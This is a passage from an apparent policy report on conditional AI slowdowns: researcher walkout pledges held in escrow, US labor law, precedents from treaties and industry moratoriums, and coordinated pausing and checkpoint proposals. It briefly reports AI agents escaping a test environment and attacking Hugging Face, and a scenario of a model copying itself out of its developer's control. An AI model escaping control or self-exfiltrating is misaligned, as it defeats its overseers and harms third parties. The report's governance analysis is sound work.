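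Even a perfect check would not exclude a real employee who signed in bad faith. A manager could ask loyal staff to sign so that the count reached N and the site published the sincere signers' names. Callisto's practice suggests that lawyers could first privately ask each signer to confirm, and the site would release names only if N people at each company did so. Organizers who expected one in five signers to be false or to back out would need 125 pledges to end up with 100.

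Secret sharing could reduce the damage from a hack or a subpoena. In Callisto's system, two points reveal the key, but organizers could use a curve that takes N points to determine. Each company's signers would unlock one part of a key, and reading the names would require all the parts. Someone who registered enough fake employees could still satisfy the condition and expose the real signers.

The running counts could also reveal who had signed. If a company's count rose from four to five the day after an argument about safety, a manager might guess who the new signer was. For harassment complaints, Ayres and Unkovic recommend publishing totals only for large groups and on a fixed schedule, such as twice a semester. But doing this for a walkout would give signers less warning that they might soon have to act.

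The proposal would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances changed, and would expect them to do so when they left the company. But if the count is public, people who are wavering can see exactly when to withdraw, and a few withdrawals when the count is one short of N could stop the whole effort. Organizers could make pledges expire after six months, so that nobody remained bound by an old decision, and bar withdrawals in the last weeks before a scheduled count.

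Many researchers at American companies hold work visas. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, so she could lose the right to stay in the country if she is dismissed. Under federal immigration rules, she does not lose her status just for joining a strike. A legal defense fund or job offers elsewhere would reduce the danger but not remove it.

Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek would face the greatest risks. The proposal warns of government scrutiny and of consequences beyond losing a job, and China has no independent unions that could support them. Leaving the two companies out would make the threshold easier to reach but might deter Western signers, because they would be giving Chinese developers time to catch up. One commenter estimated in May 2026 that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, and concluded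 that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. On that estimate, even a three-month walkout at only the leading companies could use up most of their lead.

The site cannot make anyone walk out after it publishes the names. Ayres and Unkovic describe an older device that addressed a similar weakness. Patients at a Denver addiction clinic wrote letters confessing to cocaine use, which the clinic would send if a test showed a relapse. Researchers could use a milder version by depositing signed requests for unpaid leave, which the escrow agent would send to their employers when the condition was met.

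### What US labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not lawfully fire seven non-union machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

Unlike the machinists, who were protesting about their own working conditions, the researchers would be protesting mainly about a danger to the public, which is a weaker basis for protection. In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that the Act did not protect two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were acting out of concern for the residents and not for their own conditions. Researchers could argue that a catastrophe would harm them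 too, or include demands about their own hours and safety, but they could not count on winning.

How they stopped work would also matter. An employee who takes approved leave needs no special protection. One who walks out completely might be protected, but the Board generally does not protect employees who stay at work, collect their pay and refuse part of the job. Coming in but doing only safety research could therefore be the legally riskiest option, even though it sounds the mildest. Even when a strike over pay or conditions is protected, the employer can hire permanent replacements, and the strikers then have to wait for suitable openings.

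The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help to set company policy. A supervisor is someone with real authority over other employees, for example to hire, discipline or assign work using independent judgment. Many senior researchers who lead teams, and whose absence would delay a project most, are probably supervisors. Directing AI agents would not by itself make someone a supervisor, since agents are not employees.

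California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not protect walkouts. Researchers at Google DeepMind in London would have to rely on British law, which firmly protects strikers from dismissal only when a union has called the strike after a ballot.

### Two letters from employees

OpenAI employees have already made a credible collective threat. The company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023. The following Monday, employees published a letter saying they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The letter had just over 500 signatures when it became public and soon had more than 700, from a workforce of about 770. Altman reached an agreement to return within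 two days, although one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

The signers took much less risk than participants in a research walkout would. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Senior executives signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that Altman's departure had put in doubt, so they had a financial reason to make the threat. And they all worked for one company, whose board could quickly grant their main demand. With so many colleagues and executives on the same side, they had little need for secrecy.

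The July 2026 petition for an international pacing framework, "Pacing the Frontier", was much closer in aim to the researchers' pledge, and its more than 1,200 signers came from several companies. But it asked the US government to act and did not commit its signers to anything, so they could still start larger training runs without breaking a promise.

The petition shows that a substantial number of employees want the industry to slow down, but not how many would give up three months' salary for a slowdown. The OpenAI letter shows that nearly all of a company's employees will threaten to leave when the threat requires little sacrifice and serves their interests. Neither is good evidence that employees would stop work against their managers' wishes and at their own expense, which the proposed survey is meant to test.

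### Whether a walkout would still slow development

A commenter on the proposal objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. If so, a developer could lose many of its staff and continue almost as before. The author replied that most people still think developers need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

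Suppose 30% of a developer's researchers leave and nobody replaces their work. Output falls by 30% if people do all the research, but by only 15% if AI systems do half of it and carry on unaffected. A training run that has already started may need very few people, so a three-month walkout could delay the next model by much less than three months.

This calculation treats human and AI work as interchangeable, which they may not be. If AI systems write most of the code but people must still choose the experiments and approve the results, losing a few dozen people could delay the rest of the research. The organizers would then need fewer signatures, but from senior staff, who tend to have the most money at stake and the least legal protection. The developer could respond by removing the need for human approval, which would make its research less safe.

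A walkout could draw attention from governments and the public even if it barely slowed the work. But politicians may take less notice once a company has shown it can manage without the people who left. This is a reason to hold any survey soon and to make any pledges expire.

### Sealed conditions between companies

Companies could use an escrow to tell one another the terms on which they would slow down. An executive who publicly offers a six-month delay shows her rivals how much she would concede and may alarm investors. Ayres and Unkovic describe "shared-interest escrows" for people in a similar position. At Yale in 2004, 773 people confidentially told a service whom they would like to date, and it revealed only the 856 mutual choices.

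For developers, the agent could announce the longest delay that everyone would accept. Suppose A would accept a joint delay of up to six months, B up to four and C up to three. The agent would announce three months, and the other companies would not learn that A would have accepted six. If each company has a preferred length and likes a joint delay less the further it is from that length, none can gain by misstating its preference. Naming a shorter period could only make the delay shorter than the company prefers, and naming a longer one could only make it longer than the company prefers. This assumes that every company will comply.

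Escrows for negotiation have a mixed record. Cybersettle, a commercial service that compares sealed offers in legal disputes, claims to have handled more than 250,000 cases. When Nebraska offered a similar service to people suing for money, they deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled. An escrow can find an agreement that both sides would already accept, but it does not bring their positions closer.

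With so few participants, a company could also learn about its rivals when no match occurs. If A offers to slow down on the sole condition that B does, and there is no match, A knows that B has not made a compatible offer. With four companies, A could not tell which of the other three had held out. A developer that had no intention of slowing down could still submit a generous offer to test its rivals' willingness, unless a match bound it automatically. To make a match binding, the companies would have to agree on the full text of the contract before submitting their terms. They would also have to take legal advice first, because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their plans, even through an intermediary.

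## Agreements among firms and states that waited for others

AI developers have more in common with rival companies and governments than with the crowds on PledgeBank and Kickstarter. Companies and governments have often made agreements whose value depended on competitors joining too. Some took effect only once participation reached a threshold, while others bound each member as soon as it signed but depended on the other members staying in.

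### Clothing brands in Bangladesh

In the early 2010s, global clothing brands bought from Bangladeshi factories where fires repeatedly killed workers. The brands inspected these factories themselves or hired commercial auditors, and usually kept the results private. Some brands later claimed they had found dangers at one factory and stopped ordering from it before a 2010 fire there killed 21 people. They had not warned other buyers, so the factory stayed open.

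Unions and labor rights groups proposed a binding factory safety program in Bangladesh. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed that September. But the program could not start until four major buyers had joined, and no other company would, according to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). Gap had helped write the text, then decided to continue with its own inspections. In November 2012, a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 110 workers. Several large retailers responded by proposing a vaguer plan with no binding way to settle disputes. On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed, killing over 1,100 people.

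The unions reissued the text as the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and gave brands until May 15 to endorse it, apparently without requiring a minimum number of signers. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, announced on May 13 that it would sign, and almost 40 companies followed within days. The Accord eventually had about 200 signatories and covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm. The companies had won some concessions, but the main terms had attracted only two signers the year before. The disaster and H&M's decision probably mattered more than anything in the text.

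A three-person committee selected an independent inspector, who could order repairs and publish findings. Companies and unions were equally represented on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, chose its neutral chair. If the steering committee could not resolve a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision.

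Two global unions brought such cases against two brands in 2016. The question, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, was whether the brands had made suppliers finish repairs on time and agreed on terms that let the suppliers afford them. Both brands settled, paying more than $2.3 million toward repairs (IndustriALL, 2018), and the tribunal closed the cases in July 2018. The sum was modest for a global brand, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered the cases, required that the brands' names remain confidential. Still, the unions had shown that they could make a signatory pay. A later version of the Accord added an optional streamlined form of arbitration, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*.

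The effect of the threat of arbitration is harder to judge. Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies set up a rival program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to sue. By late 2018, both programs reported that their factories had completed about 90% of the required repairs. Many factories supplied members of both, so the Alliance may have benefited from the Accord's stricter rules. Both programs also inspected factories and published the results, unlike the brands' earlier private audits.

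### Soy traders in the Amazon

In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign linked soybeans to the clearing of the Amazon, Brazil's major soy traders agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land. The rule eventually covered land cleared after July 2008. The agreement had no entry threshold, but its members bought most of the region's soy, so a farmer who cleared forest had few other customers. A working group of companies and environmental organizations used satellite images and audits to check the traders' purchases. A trader that broke the agreement risked bad publicity and losing customers, but not a fine.

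AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that found the agreement reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity. Greenpeace figures quoted in Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* show a larger effect on a different measure. The share of new soy growing on cleared land fell from 30% to 4% while Brazil's soy production tripled.

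Many farmers resented the agreement because it was stricter than the law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear 20% of their property. They argued that the traders were collectively boycotting legal crops. In August 2025, the investigative arm of Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case against two trade associations and about 30 companies. It ordered them to suspend the agreement or pay 250,000 reais a day, and told the working group to stop its audits and take its reports offline. A federal court blocked the order a few days later, and in November a Supreme Court judge suspended the whole case. The full court ruled in August 2026 that the agreement was constitutional. CADE permanently closed its case on October 7 without deciding whether the traders had harmed competition, according to Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026).

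By then, most of the large traders had already left. Mato Grosso, Brazil's biggest soy-producing state, and neighboring Rondônia had passed laws denying tax benefits to companies that took part. *STF retoma julgamento de leis estaduais* (2026) reports that the traders withdrew because of these laws, which came back into force at the start of 2026 after a suspension. The Supreme Court upheld the laws on the same day it upheld the agreement. The traders had cooperated for nearly 20 years with almost no formal penalty for leaving, but they left within weeks once staying meant losing tax benefits. The *Science* study estimates that the end of the agreement could add up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years.

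### Banks that left one after another

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 with support from the UN Environment Programme, and it shut down in 2025. Members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). A bank's pledge took effect when it joined, whatever its competitors did. Each bank set its own interim targets and reported its own progress, and the alliance could do no more than expel a bank that fell short.

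Banks began leaving the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership violated antitrust law. Departures began in the United States and spread to Canada, then to Japan, Australia and Europe. In April 2025 the alliance gave its members more flexibility over their climate targets, but banks continued to leave. On October 3, the remaining members voted to close it.

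The banks had little reason to cheat secretly because they could leave openly and lose almost nothing. A former member could keep its climate targets and still use the alliance's guidance, which remains public. Each departure also left the remaining banks more exposed to political attack. A single large member's exit can have a similar effect. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in early 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

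### Two treaties with different entry rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of these chemicals. The consumption requirement prevented 11 small countries from bringing the treaty into force by themselves, but no country with less than a third of consumption could block it alone. It entered into force on January 1, 1989, just over 15 months after countries first signed it.

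The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later, they also had to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports of products containing CFCs from them. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it was complying with the protocol.

Such trade restrictions become more powerful as membership grows. To use invented numbers, if staying out saves a country 10 and each member's refusal to trade costs it 0.5, then with 11 members it loses 5.5 and is still better off outside, but with more than 20 it is better off joining. The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of the protocol's success. Members also made joining cheaper for developing countries by giving them ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money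 from a common fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The chemical industry opposed the protocol less because it expected to sell substitutes.

Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries were supposed to have stopped producing, had been rising since about 2012. Air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later linked much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and global emissions had fallen back by 2019.

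The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

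Several governments insisted that the treaty should wait for eight states: the five recognized nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains that other governments would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight. Partly for this reason, the negotiators chose a longer list, made up of the members of a UN-linked disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. It included all eight states but also gave a veto to 36 others, three of which are among today's holdouts. Waiting for only the original eight would not have brought the treaty into force, because six of them are holdouts too.

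Although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, states have mostly behaved as if it were. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 but fewer than 12 in the three decades since. A network that monitors for explosions and airborne radioactive particles detected North Korea's tests. It has 308 certified facilities, and Trend's *Kazakhstan, CTBTO call for efforts to bring nuclear test ban into force* (2026) describes it as more than 90% complete.

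The missing ratifications still weaken verification. Inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, and the monitoring network might miss very small explosions, as Daryl Kimball explains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In 2026, the United States accused China of having conducted a very small test in June 2020. China denies testing, and the available seismic data are inconclusive. An on-site inspection might have helped to settle the dispute. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

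### High thresholds and the holdout's veto

A government worried about its rivals has good reason to demand a high threshold, because it then won't be bound while a dangerous rival remains free. According to Johnson's *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (2018), Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt argued hardest for the treaty's 44-state rule. Only Britain has ratified the treaty and remained committed to it, and the other three now help to block it. A party that demands everyone's participation may want reassurance, or it may want an agreement that never takes effect, and its rivals can't easily tell which.

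Several holdouts are also waiting for each other, which Johnson calls "after you" politics. Chinese officials told her in 2012 that China would ratify once American ratification was certain. They had considered going first, but apparently concluded that the United States might accept the concession and give nothing in return. Indian officials saw no point in reopening their debate until the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan had made its participation conditional on India's. If all these conditions were sincere, American ratification could have brought in three other states. But American ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999.

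Some of the people Johnson interviewed thought India and Pakistan might have to join at the same time, as Britain and France did in 1998. Neither would then have to go first, much as in an assurance contract. States that have already ratified could also agree to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. That would end the veto but also remove the reassurance the threshold was meant to provide.

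The Montreal Protocol could begin with fewer countries because a single holdout could do only limited damage. A small country that kept using CFCs would slow the recovery of the ozone layer slightly, and trade restrictions put pressure on it to join. But a country that develops a new nuclear weapon can threaten its neighbors even if every other state complies. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm the remaining outsiders can do and whether members can pressure them to join.

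The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact avoids most of this problem. Electoral votes decide American presidential elections, and nearly every state gives its votes to the candidate who wins that state. Members of the compact promise to give theirs to the winner of the national popular vote instead, but only once they control 270 of the 538 votes. Because 270 votes are enough to decide the election, states outside the compact cannot undermine it. Any combination of states that reaches 270 is enough, so the rules give no state a veto.

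Progress has still been slow. Since the campaign began in 2006, 18 states and Washington, D.C., with 222 electoral votes, have joined. Virginia was the latest, in April 2026, according to NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026). The Center Square's *Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College* reports that Democrats controlled the government of every state that joined. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats full control of five more states with 61 electoral votes, which would bring the total to 283 if all five joined.

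A flexible threshold can still give a candidate a veto when few candidates are left. Of the five candidate states, Pennsylvania has 19 votes and Michigan has 15. If the other four joined without Pennsylvania, the total would reach only 264 of the 270 votes needed, and without Michigan it would reach 268. Unless a state outside the five joins, the agreement therefore needs both, plus at least two of Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada, as Worcester (2026) notes in *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote*.

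Compliance with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would be easy to see, because states appoint their electors publicly. The penalty for breaking it would depend on the courts, and the US Justice Department says it will challenge the compact itself. The temptation to break it could be strong. In 2024, Kamala Harris won every current member state but lost the national popular vote, so the compact, if it had been in effect, would have required all of them to give their electoral votes to Donald Trump. To guard against defection, the compact governs an election only if its members hold at least 270 electoral votes by July 20 of that year, and a state that withdraws after that date remains bound until the next president's term begins.

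### Two moratoriums among scientists

Scientists have sometimes paused research without requiring a minimum level of participation or formal enforcement. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer-causing genes. Nobody inspected laboratories, but no scientist is widely known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until around 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health turned such precautions into formal guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that ignored them risked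 losing their funding.

The more recent restraint on mirror life partly inspired the proposed pledge for AI researchers. Mirror organisms would have molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognize mirror bacteria, which could then spread uncontrollably. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once hoped to see such organisms created, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

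Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* contrasts biologists' restraint on mirror life with the behavior of AI developers. But these biologists have given up little so far. Mirror life does not exist and may be 10 to 30 years away, according to Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026). The scientists' proposal also allows mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, postponed experiments that laboratories could already perform.

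The restraint on mirror life may become harder to maintain as the technology improves. Some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell, and RAND expects that some scientists might pursue one despite the danger, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. In its report, RAND recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, and add monitoring and verification, before anyone is close to succeeding. Scientists planned a conference to decide what would follow the 1974 moratorium, but a prohibition on mirror life would have to last indefinitely, and a single violation could be irreversible.

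### What the lasting agreements had in common

In most of the agreements that lasted, outsiders could check compliance. Factory inspectors published their findings, satellites showed where farmers had cleared forest, and monitoring stations detected banned chemicals and nuclear tests. The banks mostly reported on themselves, but better monitoring probably wouldn't have saved their alliance, because they left it publicly.

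The 1974 moratorium is an exception because it held without monitoring. It was short, and a scientist would have benefited from a forbidden experiment mainly by publishing it, which would have revealed the violation. A developer that secretly trained a better model could benefit without publishing anything, for example by using the model to speed up its own research.

Penalties are less consistent across the cases. The Accord and the Montreal Protocol both had them, but the soy moratorium lasted almost 20 years without fines, and states have largely observed a nuclear test ban that is not in force. Participants in the moratorium and the test ban had limited reasons to break them. Traders could buy soy from land that farmers had cleared earlier, and the United States alone had already conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Agreements may therefore hold without penalties, but only while members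 have little reason to break them. Tax laws in Brazilian states made it more expensive to belong to the soy agreement, and the members left.

Government support also mattered. Governments enforced the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, while public authorities turned against the soy traders in Brazil and the banks in the United States. The soy agreement is the most worrying precedent for AI developers, because it ended despite effective monitoring, broad membership and a victory in Brazil's Supreme Court. However, these are only a few well-known cases, and they differ in too many ways to show how much any one feature contributed.

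### How AI developers differ

The table compares the parties to each agreement with the developers who might join a pacing agreement.

| Agreement | Parties | What cheating could gain | How visible compliance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | About 200 brands | Lower production costs | High: inspectors visit factories |
| Soy moratorium | About 30 traders and associated companies | Access to more soy | High: satellites show cleared land |
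| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Nearly 150 banks | Profit from high-emission clients | Partial: banks report on themselves |
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly 200 countries | Cheaper chemicals | Good but slow: air samples reveal emissions |
| Nuclear test ban | 188 signatories, a few of them nuclear-armed | Better weapons | High, except for very small tests |
| Popular vote compact | 18 states and Washington, D.C. | The president a state prefers | Complete: states appoint electors publicly |
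| 1974 DNA moratorium | A small scientific field | A head start on a discovery | Low until publication |
| Mirror life | A small scientific field | Prestige, or possibly a weapon | Low inside a laboratory |
| AI pacing agreement | A few frontier developers | A lead in a very valuable technology | Low without access to a developer's computers and staff |

AI developers resemble the nuclear powers more than the countries that used CFCs, because any one developer could ruin an agreement. Like the nuclear powers, they would have reason to demand that every serious rival join. Unlike governments, they could not impose trade restrictions on a rival that stayed out, and jointly refusing to do business with it could violate competition law.

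AI developers also face an unusually strong temptation to commit violations that are hard to detect. Very small nuclear tests are hard to detect, but they are probably less useful than large ones for designing new weapons. In AI, a small team might find a more efficient training method without using enough computing power to attract attention, and the method could be worth more than a large training run. Monitoring that catches only large violations would therefore protect developers less well than it protects the members of a test ban.

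Delays in detecting and resolving violations would matter more in an agreement between AI developers. The Bangladesh arbitrations took about two years to close, and scientists reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions about six years after it began. The ozone layer recovers over decades, so countries could still correct the problem, but an AI developer that raced undetected for even one year might be too far ahead for its rivals to catch up.

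## Designs for a conditional slowdown among AI developers

Like any commitment, a pacing agreement has to specify what triggers it, which activity it restricts, who adjudicates and how a member can leave. It also has to specify which developers are members, which of them must join before it takes effect, and how long the restriction lasts.

A poor choice on one term can make the others pointless. If members restrict only the release of new models, the option Elon Musk left open, they could still use unreleased models to build better ones. The public would see fewer new products, but the most advanced models would improve almost as fast as before.

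### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one developer's model proves dangerous, every developer with a similar model should stop work on it. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models of its own.
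3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. They would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models too, because nobody can recall weights after they are published.

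Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, only that failures should be rare because the remedy is so drastic. They also don't define a similar model, which could mean one with a comparable design, size, training data or amount of computing power. A developer cannot tell whether its model resembles a rival's without knowing how the rival built it, and developers guard that information closely. An auditor who had seen both models could compare them without revealing the details.

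Like an if-then commitment, the scheme starts when a model crosses a threshold. But the developer that reports the danger does not have to stop alone, which removes one reason to hide a bad test result.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outside evaluators | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
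| Agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required by law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

In the voluntary version, developers would publish test results before releasing a model, and outsiders would press them to pause if the results looked bad. Alaga and Schuett rank this version last. A developer that runs its own tests can design them, deliberately or not, so that its models pass. But this version is closest to current practice, and developers can respond to a scare without anyone amending a contract or a law.

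A pausing agreement would add penalties and an independent arbitrator. In many countries it is difficult to force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer could refuse to pause and pay the penalty instead. Developers could also each contract with the Frontier Model Forum instead of with each other. The Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would make pausing a condition of membership.

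Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising because it comes close to balancing what would be good for society with what companies might accept. Every model would face the same tests and thresholds. But members would have to trust one organization with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. If they chose different auditors, a developer that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. The tests themselves can also be dangerous, since an evaluator testing whether a model will seek power has to encourage it to try.

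Only a legal requirement would bind developers who refused to sign, though it would apply only to those within the lawmakers' jurisdiction.

### What has become of the idea

No group of developers has announced an agreement of this kind, but some of what one would need now exists. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that only one organization, ARC Evals, could serve as a shared auditor. ARC Evals has since become METR, the nonprofit that agreed in October 2026 to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. An evaluator working inside several developers could recognize that a danger found at one also existed at another, but it could not order either of them to stop.

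Events in 2026 came close to testing coordinated pausing. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI paused some of its training. In September, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is roughly what the third step of coordinated pausing would require.

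But no rule obliged other developers to pause, so OpenAI had carried out the second step of the scheme without the third. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

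### Checkpoints and common limits

The second step of Amodei's September plan is coordination among developers in democratic countries, which could take the form of capability checkpoints. Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities without human help at a certain success rate. Before developing it further or deploying it, its developer would have to obtain specified certifications of the model's alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei also suggested that developers could coordinate to set limits on the computing power they use for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI systems.

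A checkpoint can protect the leader less well than a coordinated pause. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and passing a checkpoint takes four months. A reaches the checkpoint at month zero and resumes work at month four. B reaches it at month three and resumes at month seven, so A recovers its three-month lead. But if B can copy A's safety work and pass in two months, it resumes at month five, and A's lead shrinks to one month. In a coordinated pause, B would have stopped on the same day as A. An advantage of checkpoints is that nobody has to decide which models are similar.

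Developers would also need a common measure of capability. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until new monitoring and safety mechanisms were in place. Sam Altman backed the proposal.

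The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists log-perplexity measurements that OpenAI published, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, compared with 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69. Small differences can therefore separate very different models, and a limit set wrong by 0.05 could take effect much too early or too late.

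Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test sets, which makes their figures hard to compare. Letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could keep improving a model without crossing the limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code. OpenAI has not proposed a first limit, a body to verify compliance or a penalty.

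Both companies published further proposals on November 30. According to Diario TI, the main difference is that OpenAI wants the developers to agree on standards, while Amodei wants a law. Under his proposal, public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or deployment. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor.

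Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait on its own. The wait would delay research by less than 14 days, because staff can continue working with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. During the wait, the company would do research that would take 21 days without AI, instead of 28, and could make up the difference in three and a half days with the new model. Under the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would delay research by about three weeks. A waiting period mainly prevents a company from using a new model to develop its successor before anyone has examined the new model.

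### Exchanging plans before a crisis

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) starts from the possibility that prevention will fail. Developers have published the thresholds at which they would tighten their own safeguards, but they know little about how other developers would respond to an emergency and might have to discuss it for the first time during one.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot yet improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard format, naming the threshold for action, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority could keep the plans confidential, and would check them for gaps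 and conflicts. It might find, for instance, that developer A intends to pause only if developer B does, that B intends to wait for instructions from the government, and that the government expects the companies to decide.

A registry could reveal this kind of standoff, but filing a plan does not by itself commit a developer to following it. Mengesha therefore suggests that companies post bonds they would lose if they didn't follow their plans, and that good plans could earn them access to public computing power or government contracts.

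Companies have reasons to resist. Vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while a precise trigger limits what managers can do later and may go off when there is no danger. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate. Developers who disagree about which capabilities are dangerous would face a similar problem. They could learn what their rivals intend by exchanging plans, but that would not resolve their disagreement about where the danger begins.

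### How an agreement should end

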